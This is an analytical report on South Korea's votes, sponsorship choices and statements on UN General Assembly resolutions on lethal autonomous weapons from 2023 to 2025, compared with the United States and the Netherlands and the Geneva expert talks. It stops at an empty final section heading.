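# South Korea's votes on UN General Assembly resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons systems

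## The two UN forums and South Korea's position before the first vote

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once a person has activated them, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Since 2023 they have also voted every year on an Austrian-led resolution about them in the UN General Assembly in New York. South Korea takes part in both forums. It is an ally of the United States and the partner of the Netherlands on a separate resolution about military artificial intelligence, so those two countries are the natural comparison for its votes. Before the first vote, in November 2023, South Korea had signed at least three joint texts on the subject. The United States had signed all three and the Netherlands one.

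### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A gun on a fixed mount beside a border fence might have cameras and software that detect people. If the software alerts a soldier, who looks at the screen and decides whether to fire, a human has chosen the target. If the soldier only switches the gun on in the evening and the software decides whom to shoot during the night, the gun is an autonomous weapon. An armed drone with a remote pilot is not an autonomous weapon, and Korea Peace Now's *Killer Robots and South Korea* (2020) makes the same distinction.

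The border gun is an easy case, but autonomous weapons are harder to define in general. In 2020 a Harvard Law School programme found no definition in any international legal instrument on armed conflict (HLS PILAC, *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views*, 2020). The working definitions are similar but not identical. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) describes autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage one or more targets after activation. In 2023 South Korea and five partners wrote of systems that "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force". In December 2025 the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from the Geneva expert group, still had brackets around part of its characterization, which usually means that delegations have not agreed on the wording.

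Delegations argue over such details because the definition determines what a ban or a rule would cover. For decades, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. A wide definition would include these guns, while a narrow one could exclude nearly everything that armies now own. Defining the weapons is also technically difficult. The Geneva group concluded in 2018 that autonomy is a spectrum, that different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it, and that any threshold would shift as technology changes. The group still spent much of its August 2024 session on terminology, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*.

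### Geneva and New York

The Geneva treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons, such as mines, through separate protocols. It has 128 parties, and the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament stresses in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that they include all the major military powers. Some other weapons treaties do not include them all. In 2016 the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons, which began work in 2017. Its current mandate, as reproduced by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, is to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This leaves open whether the result will be a treaty or something softer. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, that question has divided the group from the start,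 with states disagreeing over whether existing law is clear enough or new rules are needed.

Consensus means in practice that any one party can stop a decision, or even a meeting. In March 2022 Russia complained that sanctions made it harder for its experts to travel to Geneva and refused to let the GGE meet formally. The dispute used up two of the session's five days, and the rest went ahead informally with the webcast off. Acheson (2022), in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror*, described the dispute for a disarmament campaign that wants a treaty, and concluded that states should negotiate one elsewhere. Governments have done so before, agreeing the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN machinery and the nuclear weapons ban through the General Assembly.

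In the General Assembly, all 193 members have a vote and a majority decides. Perrin (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, reports that 166 states voted for the December 2024 resolution, 15 abstained, and Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. A single objection could have blocked the same text in Geneva. But a resolution of this kind is only a recommendation and obliges no state to give up a weapon, whereas a new CCW protocol would bind every state that joined it. A resolution can still set up meetings, ask for reports and, if the majority wants it, open treaty negotiations without the consent of the states that object.

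Some states that backed the Assembly resolution still wanted to work in Geneva, so a yes vote in New York is not evidence that a state has given up on the CCW. Switzerland, an early sponsor, told the UN General Assembly First Committee's *19th meeting* (2023) on 23 October, shortly before the first vote, that it hoped to give the CCW the impetus to start negotiations. Finland called the GGE the right forum. Russia said that moving the issue to any other platform, including the UN, would be counterproductive.

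### How the Assembly votes

A draft resolution goes first to the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, which normally votes in late October or early November. If the draft passes, the full Assembly, or plenary, takes the final vote some weeks later. The same states sit in both, so the two votes tend to have similar totals, though a delegation can change its vote or miss one of the votes. States can vote yes, vote no or abstain, and abstentions do not count towards the majority.

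A state can express more than its vote on the whole resolution shows. It can co-sponsor the draft, which is a stronger sign of support than a yes vote. Sponsors are listed at the top of the document, and the UN General Assembly's October draft, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), opens with 21 of them. A state can also request a separate vote on a single paragraph before the vote on the whole, so that it can oppose, for example, a new round of talks and still vote for the resolution that contains it.

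The third device is the explanation of vote, a statement in which a state or group of states gives its reasons and its reading of the text. These statements matter a good deal for South Korea because they contain details of its position that the vote tally does not show. When the Republic of Korea (2024) wrote to the other CCW parties about that year's resolution, it referred them to a joint explanation of vote for those details.

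### What South Korea said in Geneva

South Korea has attended the CCW meetings on autonomous weapons since the first one in 2014. In its clearest early statement, in 2015, it said it was "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control" because they might malfunction, might leave nobody accountable and raised ethical concerns. It also wanted to develop peaceful uses of robots. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) quoted the statement in a letter to Foreign Minister Kang Kyung-wha, after the university KAIST and the company Hanwha Systems had opened a joint centre for military AI. The campaign asked her to explain the centre's purpose and to work towards a treaty.

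South Korea's 2018 statement to the GGE had a different emphasis. According to Digital Watch's country profile *Republic of Korea*, the delegation argued that the international community should not ignore the role of defensive autonomous weapons, and that international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars may be fought, should apply to the development, deployment and use of all weapons. This does not contradict the 2015 statement, since a defensive weapon can remain under human control, but it shows that South Korea was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

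At the disrupted session of March 2022, South Korea said that common understanding of these weapons was still at an early stage. Acheson reports the remark with some impatience, and partly from second-hand accounts. South Korea still co-authored a proposal at the same session, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), with Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposal restated the applicable law and added practices such as legal reviews, realistic testing, operator training and incident reporting. Governments would implement these "as appropriate" and share their experience voluntarily.

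The United States presented the paper as a way to move past abstract debates about terminology and towards measures that could win consensus, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 4*. Japan (2022) wanted to consolidate what eight years of talks had already produced. Their reasons for the paper's form should not be taken as South Korea's.

Several delegations reportedly found the paper a reasonable compromise. Others thought it far too permissive, and New Zealand objected that it seemed to allow systems that select targets without a human operator. Palestine complained that everything would depend on what each state chose to implement. Ten delegations, including Argentina, the Philippines and Palestine, proposed a new binding protocol instead. The Netherlands joined neither proposal and submitted a separate paper that year with Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Spain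 and Sweden. That paper appears in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a survey by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

### The joint statement of October 2022

Seven months later, these groups agreed on a common text. On 21 October 2022, Austria read the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) to the First Committee on behalf of 70 states. The signatories include South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands, but not China, India, Israel or Russia.

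The signatories saw an "urgent need" to address the risks through "appropriate rules and measures". They emphasised that humans must exert appropriate control, judgement and involvement in the use of weapons and remain accountable for it. They also noted growing agreement on the two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the others. They recognised the importance of working on a framework for autonomous weapons, "including through internationally agreed rules and limits".

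That goes further than voluntary good practices, but not as far as a treaty. The examples of measures in the text range from principles and good practices to limitations and constraints, and a government could sign with either end in mind. The signatories also conceded that they might understand words like "control" and "judgement" differently. They praised the work in the CCW while admitting that it had been hard to turn into concrete results, and they urged all UN members, not just the CCW parties, to intensify their consideration of the issue. By signing, South Korea accepted the two-tier idea and a discussion in New York, but we cannot infer from this whether it wanted new law.

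### The draft articles

The answer is in the next paper. For the GGE's session of March 2023 the same six states turned their principles into draft articles, and they had revised the text by 13 March. Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom, and the United States' *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) has seven articles, and the first contains the prohibitions. It starts from the existing rule against any weapon that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. From this the six states derive three limits on design. Nobody may design an autonomous weapon

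- to target civilians or civilian objects, or to spread terror among civilians;
- to conduct engagements that would invariably cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage;
- to conduct engagements for which the commanders and operators would not be responsible.

The six states also say developers must be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects as far as the law requires in the circumstances of its use. They ask for rigorous testing and legal review to help achieve this, and for consideration of built-in limits on an operation's target types, area, duration and scale. They also mention self-destruct mechanisms and measures to counter operators' tendency to trust the machine too much.

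Articles 2 to 6 deal with use and accountability. A soldier may rely on autonomous functions to find and attack targets, but only in good faith and with due diligence. How much reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function should perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. Commanders must intend to strike military objectives, must not attack when they expect excessive civilian harm, and need to assess feasible precautions such as warnings, monitoring or a different time of day. According to the paper, using an autonomous weapon may itself be a precaution if it would spare more civilians than the alternatives. States should keep the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, train their operators, and investigate incidents that may break the law.

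The draft articles clarify what existing IHL requires, but under Article 7 they "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". The preamble cites the International Court of Justice's opinion that the cardinal principles of IHL apply to all weapons, including those of the future. On that view, there is no gap for a treaty to fill, and the remaining work is to spell out how existing rules apply to new weapons. South Korea had told the GGE something similar on its own behalf in 2018.

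Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had joined as co-authors by 2025, when eleven states submitted draft articles under the same title, according to the list in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The Netherlands again did not join, and that year signed on to a paper on the "human element" with ten other European states.

### What supporters of a treaty find missing

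The draft articles lack binding force. Stop Killer Robots' *Growing Consensus on Policy at UN Discussions on AWS* (2022) had reported scepticism among states about non-binding principles months before the articles existed, and Article 7 does not address it. None of the seven articles mentions ethics or contains the phrase "meaningful human control". South Korea had used that phrase in 2015, when it also gave ethics as one of three reasons for its worry.

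The ICRC and the six states also differ on what the rules should say. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to limit all others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. The six states keep the wider definition in existing law, under which a civilian building can become a military objective through its location, purpose or use.

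The draft and the ICRC's rule could treat the border gun differently. Article 3 of the draft would let commanders use an autonomous weapon inside a specific location that is itself a military objective, in order to keep enemy forces out, as long as the weapon is reliable enough to confine its force to that place. A gun that fires on people who enter a defended strip of ground could meet these conditions, but the ICRC's rule would prohibit it outright.

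The two sides disagree less about structure than their slogans suggest. Italy, a co-sponsor of the Austrian draft, described the two-tier approach to the First Committee in October 2023 as a recognition that weapons unable to comply with IHL are already "de facto prohibited" and that states should regulate the others. South Korea could have described its own draft articles the same way. In the same debate, Spain wanted a GGE mandate that would lead to negotiations on a legally binding instrument. The draft articles offer no support for that goal.

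## The 2023 resolution and South Korea's views for the Secretary-General

Austria's draft asked for a report based on states' views, a much smaller step than the negotiations Spain wanted. South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands all voted for the draft in late 2023. They still disagreed about a good deal, as shown by their sponsorship choices, their statements around the vote and the views they sent to the UN Secretary-General in May 2024.

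### What the Assembly asked for

In the preamble to UN General Assembly resolution 78/241, member states affirm that international law, including the UN Charter, IHL and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. They worry about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups, but recognise that new technologies might help to protect civilians in some circumstances. One paragraph credits the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted and South Korea co-organised in February 2023.

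The resolution has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly stresses the urgent need to address the concerns, "in particular through" the GGE. In the second, it asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views and submit a substantive report to its next session. In the third, it also invites views from international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and in the fourth, it puts the topic on the following year's agenda.

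The resolution does not define autonomous weapons, prohibit any of them, set a deadline or call for treaty negotiations. It also omits the phrase "human control" and instead asks for views on "the role of humans in the use of force". A government that dislikes the idea of a fixed standard of human control, as the United States does, could accept that wording without changing its position.

### Who voted for it and who sponsored it

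The First Committee approved the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. South Korea voted yes, as did the United States and the Netherlands (United Nations, 2023). Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted no. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

Before that, the committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs, and all three countries, including South Korea, voted yes on each one. Some other supporters of the draft registered doubts by abstaining on individual paragraphs. Poland, by then a co-author of the draft articles that South Korea and the United States had submitted in Geneva, abstained on three, including the one about risks to global security. South Africa abstained on the request for a report, which it considered expensive and unnecessary because the CCW parties had already made their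 views known.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution in plenary on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the UN roll call again records all three countries voting yes. The yes total was lower than in the committee mainly because thirteen states that had voted yes there did not vote in plenary, including Sierra Leone, which had sponsored the draft. Only Madagascar and South Sudan moved from yes to abstention, while Niger moved from no to abstention.

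The three countries differ more clearly on sponsorship. The UN General Assembly catalogue lists the Netherlands among the 27 original sponsors, and later additions brought the total to 43, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). South Korea and the United States are not on the list. Neither are Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and the United Kingdom, so none of the seven governments then backing the draft articles sponsored the resolution, though all seven voted for it.

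Human Rights Watch argued in *Killer Robots* (2024) that countries that had approved the resolution should now promote treaty negotiations. This is a reasonable request from a campaigner, but it does not follow from the vote, since several governments that voted yes told the committee the same day that they did not want such negotiations yet.

### South Korea's explanation of vote

South Korea explained its vote immediately afterwards. Its delegate, Kim Sunghoon, first discussed two other drafts, on the treaties that ban cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. South Korea had abstained on both, and Kim cited the "unique security situation" on the Korean peninsula each time. The United States also abstained on both, and the Netherlands voted for both. Kim did not cite that situation when he turned to autonomous weapons, but the resolution on them did not promote a ban.

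He thanked the sponsors, though in the record he thanks Australia, presumably a mistake for Austria. He said that the GGE should remain the "central and unique forum" for the issue and that the international community should be careful not to undermine it. He also wanted a balance between the benefits and risks of new technology, and mentioned that South Korea would host the second REAIM summit in 2024.

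Kim added that "setting an arbitrary deadline would not be helpful", especially while states were still discussing the GGE's next mandate. The draft contained no deadline, and he did not say which one he meant. According to Stop Killer Robots, Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric had jointly called on 5 October for states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026, and Kim was most likely referring to that deadline. He may also have had a time limit on the GGE in mind.

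The American delegate was more explicit. She said the United States supported the draft because the Secretary-General's report could contribute to the GGE's work, but it opposed any parallel process. She said the time was "not right" to begin negotiating a binding instrument, that states first had to clarify how existing law applies, and that the draft articles remained the best way to do that. Australia made nearly the same argument. Kim did not say whether or when a treaty should come, but his statement was short and covered three resolutions, so the omission may not mean much.

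South Korea's view of the GGE was close to Russia's. Russia called the GGE the "only and best forum" and voted no because it saw the draft as an attempt to move the subject to the UN. The United States thought a UN report could feed into the Geneva talks. South Korea warned against undermining the GGE, but its yes vote suggests that, like the United States, it did not see the report as a threat to the group.

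### What South Korea told the Secretary-General

The UN's disarmament office invited submissions on 1 February 2024. South Korea's submission is dated 24 May, a day before the deadline, and takes up about a page of the annex to the Secretary-General's report (UN General Assembly document A/79/88). The report is dated 1 July, but the UN released it on 6 August, according to the Arms Control Association.

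South Korea begins by repeating, almost word for word, the resolution's statement that new technologies hold promise for human welfare and could in certain circumstances help to protect civilians. It then asks for a balance between benefits and risks, and between humanitarian considerations and military necessity. Its working definition covers weapons that, once activated, can "identify, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

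South Korea accepts the two-tier approach but leaves the details of regulation to further discussion. It wants the GGE to formulate "elements of prohibition and regulation" by consensus, in a way that is practical, realistic and based on science. To reduce risks, it proposes training for military personnel, safeguards such as data protection, and exchanges of lessons learned and national policies. It refers readers to the draft articles for its "basic position".

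According to South Korea, a degree of human involvement is "not necessarily a requirement" for compliance with IHL. In its view, compliance depends on whether an attack respects three principles: distinction between civilians and military targets, proportionality between civilian harm and military advantage, and precautions to spare civilians. How much human involvement this takes varies from case to case.

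A few lines later, South Korea calls for "a responsible chain of human command and control" throughout a weapon's life cycle. Taken literally, the two statements are in tension, since a chain of command is a form of human involvement. South Korea probably wants humans to be responsible for the weapon without necessarily approving each shot. On this reading, the border gun that a soldier switches on in the evening could be lawful if it reliably distinguishes soldiers from civilians, and if a commander decided to deploy it there and answers for the result. Even so, the emphasis has changed since 2015, when South Korea was wary of weapons that "remove meaningful human control", a phrase it does not use in 2024.

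South Korea also leaves open what kind of instrument should contain the prohibitions. Its submission does not mention a treaty, a protocol or the Secretary-General's deadline. Stop Killer Robots lists South Korea as not supporting a binding instrument, which is right in the sense that it offered no support. The campaign lists Russia the same way, although South Korea wants the GGE to write new restrictions and Russia told the Secretary-General that it saw no convincing grounds for any.

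### Compared with the American and Dutch submissions

The three governments wrote within a week of each other and covered much of the same ground.

| | South Korea (24 May 2024) | United States (23 May 2024) | Netherlands (17 May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Identifies, selects and engages targets after activation, with no further operator intervention | No formal definition; refers to weapons that can select and engage targets | Selects and applies force after activation, with no further human intervention; nominal input does not count |
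| Role of humans | Not always needed for compliance with IHL; keep a responsible chain of command | "Appropriate levels of human judgment"; avoids "meaningful human control" | Some judgement and control throughout the life cycle; the level depends on context |
| Existing IHL | Applies to all weapons; agree on measures to ensure compliance | Already provides the framework; clarify how it applies | Applies, but needs specification and an explicit prohibition |
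| Human rights law | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Relevant in and outside armed conflict |
| Benefits | May help to protect civilians | Greater precision; machines may do some tasks better | None mentioned |
| Binding instrument | No position | No position here; "not right" to start negotiating in November 2023 | Yes, preferably a new CCW protocol |
| Forum | GGE, the "central and unique forum" | GGE, the "best opportunity" | GGE, the "main international forum" |

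South Korea is closer on most of this to the United States, with which it shares the draft articles. The United States makes the argument at greater length, pointing out that armed forces have for decades used weapons that select and engage targets, such as the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems and missiles that lock on to a target after launch. It argues that if such features make an attack more precise, they serve one of the main purposes of IHL. It considers "control" the wrong focus, because a person steering a weapon by hand has more control over it but may hit the wrong building. In its view, the better test is whether the machine carries out what its commander and operator intended. The United States expects autonomous functions to be the appropriate choice more often as engineers improve the technology.

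South Korea reaches a similar rule, that the amount of human involvement should depend on the case, but with much less argument. It gives no examples of existing weapons, makes no prediction about future ones and offers no general criticism of the concept of control. This makes its position harder to assess, because we do not know which weapons it had in mind.

The Dutch submission differs from South Korea's in two ways that matter in practice, the first of which is how it treats nominal human input. Suppose the border gun picks a target and a soldier presses a button to confirm without looking at the screen. A manufacturer could say that the gun is not autonomous because a human intervened, but the Netherlands would still count it as an autonomous weapon. Palestine, which devoted most of its submission to this loophole, warned that companies were already designing systems to require as little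 human input as possible. South Korea's definition depends on "further intervention by an operator" and does not specify whether pressing the button without looking would qualify.

The Netherlands also suggests specific weapons that a ban should cover, including systems that can change their own task, goal or rules of engagement without human approval. It considers these inherently unpredictable and outside a responsible chain of command. South Korea names only the general categories in existing law, such as weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. These categories are easier to agree on, but they give engineers and military lawyers less guidance on whether a particular design is allowed.

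All three prefer the GGE, so the choice of forum does not explain their disagreement about a treaty. The same is true of other governments. Stop Killer Robots counted 58 submissions from states, groups of states and intergovernmental organisations, of which 35 supported negotiating a binding instrument and 27 regarded the CCW as the preferable or appropriate forum. These figures add up to 62, so at least four submissions did both, including the Dutch one.

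### The Secretary-General's deadline

In the report's conclusions, Guterres repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. He said it should prohibit autonomous weapons that no human controls or oversees "and that cannot be used in compliance with" IHL, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. He called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives politically unacceptable and morally repugnant, and said that autonomously targeting humans would cross a moral line. He also urged the CCW parties to complete the GGE's mandate as soon as possible, and encouraged the Assembly to continue considering the issue as well.

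The gap between Guterres's proposed ban and South Korea's position depends partly on how the word "and" in his proposal is read. If the ban covers only weapons that both lack human control and cannot be used lawfully, South Korea already wants to prohibit them, and the dispute is about legal form and timing. If it covers weapons that meet either condition, South Korea also objects to its substance, because it does not think that a lack of human involvement always makes a weapon unlawful. Guterres's remarks about the moral line suggest that he wanted the broader ban. The Netherlands shares his preference for binding law, but it endorsed neither the 2026 date nor a general ban on targeting people.

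Later in November 2023, after South Korea had complained about arbitrary deadlines, the CCW parties agreed that the GGE should report to their 2026 review conference. The United States described this mandate as pointing towards an instrument by that year. But a set of non-binding principles could satisfy the mandate, whereas Guterres wanted a treaty by 2026.

States that support a treaty argue it would clarify how IHL applies, close gaps and prevent each country from making up its own rules. Norway thinks a prohibition has to be binding to be meaningful. New Zealand points out that states already have to review new weapons for legality, but that there are no common standards for these reviews and no duty to publish the results. It also doubts that a review can reliably predict what an autonomous weapon will do on a given occasion. Voluntary exchanges of the kind South Korea proposes could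 spread good practice, but a government with something to hide could choose not to take part.

Supporters also have a case for using the Assembly. New Zealand noted that most CCW parties are in the global North, and Stop Killer Robots welcomed the report for including concerns that the Geneva talks had not reflected.

On the other side, Canada said it was unclear what gaps a new treaty would fill. The United States and Australia wanted states to agree on existing law first. Their position has some merit, since states that cannot agree on what the law already requires will struggle to negotiate new law. But the GGE had been meeting since 2017, and neither government said how much clarification would be enough. Negotiating a text might also be the quickest way to find out where states disagree.

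The argument for consensus in Geneva is stronger. The United States warned that efforts which leave out interested states, or proceed without consensus, could produce fragmented rules. A treaty without the main military powers would not bind the countries best able to build these weapons. But South Korea wants elements of prohibition and regulation, and consensus lets Russia block them in Geneva, the forum South Korea prefers. Russia told the Secretary-General that even discussions of "rules of conduct" for autonomous weapons were premature.

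## The 2024 resolution and the New York consultations of May 2025

In late 2024 the General Assembly decided to hold two days of its own talks on autonomous weapons. South Korea voted for the resolution that set up the talks but abstained on all five paragraphs about them. It was more cautious on this point than its ally the United States, which voted for those paragraphs, as did the Netherlands.

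### What resolution 79/62 added

In resolution 79/62, the UN General Assembly decided to convene "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025. The consultations were open to all UN members, including those outside the CCW, and to the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and companies. Participants would discuss the Secretary-General's report, including matters that the GGE had not yet covered in detail, but had no mandate to negotiate a text.

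The Assembly tied the talks closely to the GGE's work in Geneva. The talks had to support the group's mandate and, if possible, follow one of its meetings, and the Assembly invited the group's chair to brief participants. It also encouraged states outside the CCW to join the treaty or attend the GGE as observers. These provisions could partly reassure a government worried about a rival process.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), the Assembly did not mandate negotiations on a treaty because a few states, notably the United States, "vigorously opposed" doing so. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024) reports that Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official who was a key figure behind the draft, regretted that the talks would last only two days and that the text did not focus more on regulation. He still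 welcomed the new venue as a way to push the issue up the political agenda.

### How the three countries voted

The First Committee approved the draft on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands all voted yes, according to the roll calls in the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (2024). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. The plenary vote on 2 December was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands again voted yes.

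India, which had voted no in the committee in 2023, now abstained, while Mali and Niger moved from no to yes. But Poland moved from yes to abstention, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine also abstained, though none of them had done so in the committee a year earlier. Poland and the three Baltic states were co-authors of South Korea's draft articles by 2025, so states that shared its legal position evidently did not always vote yes.

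South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands did not sponsor the draft. Of the three, only the Netherlands had sponsored the 2023 resolution. The number of sponsors fell from 43 to 28.

The committee also voted separately on 19 paragraphs. South Korea abstained on seven, the United States abstained on one, and the Netherlands voted yes on all 19. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) lists Russia and Israel as the states that requested votes on the draft.

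| Subject of the paragraph | Result | South Korea | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International law that applies, including criminal law | 142-1-11 | Abstained | Yes | Yes |
| The Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | 135-2-19 | Abstained | Abstained | Yes |
| The Assembly's own role in peace and security | 147-0-9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Holding consultations in 2025 | 133-3-19 | Abstained | Yes | Yes |
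| Inviting the GGE chair | 134-3-18 | Abstained | Yes | Yes |
| Two days in New York, open to all | 131-4-20 | Abstained | Yes | Yes |
| Support from the Secretary-General | 135-3-18 | Abstained | Yes | Yes |
| Timing after a GGE meeting | 134-3-18 | Abstained | Yes | Yes |
| The topic on the 2025 agenda | 144-2-9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the eleven states that had backed the draft articles by 2025, six abstained on holding the consultations (Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and South Korea), Poland voted no, and Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States voted yes. The United States may have been satisfied once the draft resolution contained no mandate to negotiate. South Korea did vote to reaffirm the Assembly's role in peace and security and to return to the topic in 2025, so it objected to a new round of talks, not to the Assembly discussing these weapons.

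South Korea's abstention on the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty was consistent with what it had said about arbitrary deadlines. Australia, Canada and the United States also abstained. Japan and the United Kingdom voted yes, presumably because the Assembly only "noted" the calls and did not endorse them.

The abstention on international law is harder to explain. The new text added international criminal law, under which individuals can stand trial for war crimes, to the bodies of law listed in 2023. The ten other states behind the draft articles all voted yes. South Korea may have objected to the addition, but that would be hard to reconcile with its own call for a responsible chain of command. The delegate may instead have abstained by mistake.

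### The joint explanation of vote

South Korea set out its view of the new talks ten days after the committee vote, in a working paper for the annual meeting of the CCW parties. It called the GGE "the most appropriate forum for developing normative and operational frameworks for LAWS" and wanted the parties to stay "fully focused" on the group's mandate. It supported outreach to states outside the treaty and hoped the informal meeting in New York would help the GGE fulfil its mandate.

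For details, the paper refers readers to "our Explanation of Vote jointly delivered by a group of states", but it does not repeat the group's reasons or name its members. Reaching Critical Will lists only one group explanation on this draft, delivered by the United States, so South Korea very probably meant that one.

If so, the group's members had voted differently on the consultations their statement addressed, since the United States had supported them and South Korea had abstained. The statement is therefore unlikely to have rejected the consultations outright. The group more likely accepted them on the condition that they serve the GGE and do not compete with it. South Korea makes that point in its working paper and made it again with a group of states in May 2025.

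An explanation of vote does not change a resolution. The consultations would go ahead on the terms the majority had approved, and no other government had to accept South Korea's reading of them. The statement is useful in later votes. For example, Austria might propose ten days of talks the following year and argue that every state that voted for the first two days had accepted New York as a place to negotiate. South Korea could answer that it abstained on those paragraphs and recorded its reservations at the time. It could then vote against the longer talks without contradicting itself.

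By voting yes with reservations rather than no, South Korea also stays on good terms with the sponsors, avoids voting with North Korea, and can support the parts of the text it likes, such as the paragraph welcoming the REAIM summit it hosted in September. The drawback is that the total of 161 yes votes overstates support for the New York talks.

Other governments that also preferred Geneva voted differently from South Korea. India abstained, and *India’s Explanation of Vote* (2024), from its Permanent Mission to the UN, said the GGE was already addressing "the full range of challenges and concerns". Russia voted no because it thought the draft pursued the same "unacceptable goal" as the 2023 resolution, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). South Korea's yes vote does not mean that it cared less about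 the GGE than India did.

### The GGE's mandate and its Dutch chair

The group that South Korea wanted to protect had received its first three-year mandate in 2023. The CCW parties asked it to take the treaty's existing protocols into account and to finish, if possible, before the end of 2025, a year before its report was due. South Korea had warned against arbitrary deadlines, but it accepted this one as a CCW party.

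The chair is Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He writes the rolling text, which he called his "best guess" at what the elements could look like, and revises it after each formal session. In his briefing to the New York consultations, published by the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference, he described the text's five parts: a working characterisation of the weapons, the application of international humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility and accountability.

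Human control remained one of the hardest issues. After the March 2025 session, in den Bosch proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". He said that an operator who takes a device out of its box has "probably not" intervened in its use. By that standard, switching on the border gun in the evening would not by itself count as intervening. A commander who also chose its location, hours and permitted targets might have indirect control, but the group had not decided whether indirect control is enough.

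In den Bosch told the meeting that everybody seemed to agree on the need for some human involvement or judgement. South Korea's 2024 submission supports that need only if a responsible chain of command counts as human involvement. South Korea called the rolling text "highly valuable and constructive" in November 2024, but that was before the new phrase appeared.

The chairmanship makes Dutch statements harder to interpret. The Netherlands wants a binding CCW protocol, but a chair who needs consensus cannot campaign for one. In den Bosch said in New York that agreement on a legally binding instrument was "something that goes beyond our present mandate". This accurately described the mandate and does not mean the Dutch government had changed its position. The Netherlands spoke separately at the meeting in its national capacity. Neutrality might also explain why the Netherlands stopped sponsoring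 the Austrian resolution, although Italy stopped too and did not hold the chair.

### The consultations of May 2025

Officials from 96 countries, including at least two dozen from states outside the CCW, met in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Guterres and the ICRC president opened the meeting by repeating their call for a treaty by 2026.

After in den Bosch's briefing, Australia read a statement for 21 states, including South Korea, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. The group called the GGE the "best opportunity to make progress" and warned that "a process outside the GGE would take us backwards rather than forwards". They saw the consultations as a chance to tell other governments about the work in Geneva and invite them to join the CCW. None of the 21 had sponsored the resolution, but they quoted its promise that the talks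 would support the GGE's mandate and thanked the sponsors for it (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025).

The group agreed on little besides the forum. Thirteen of its members had voted for holding the consultations, seven had abstained and Poland had voted no. In 2022 Finland, France, Germany and Sweden had put forward a different proposal from South Korea's. The statement takes no position on a treaty, so governments could sign it whether or not they wanted one.

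The United States and the Netherlands did not join the statement. A Dutch signature would have been awkward, since the statement praises the Dutch chair and pledges to support him. The United States spoke separately, and South Korea followed with its own national statement. The United States had opposed any process parallel to the GGE in 2023, so its absence from the group is weak evidence of a disagreement about the forum.

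The May 2025 consultations included sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists no speakers from the group of 21 states or the United States in any of these sessions, while the Netherlands spoke in three. South Korea seems to have used the consultations to say which forum should handle the issue, leaving discussion of the five topics largely to others, such as Austria, Mexico, Costa Rica and Ireland.

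### The dispute over the forum

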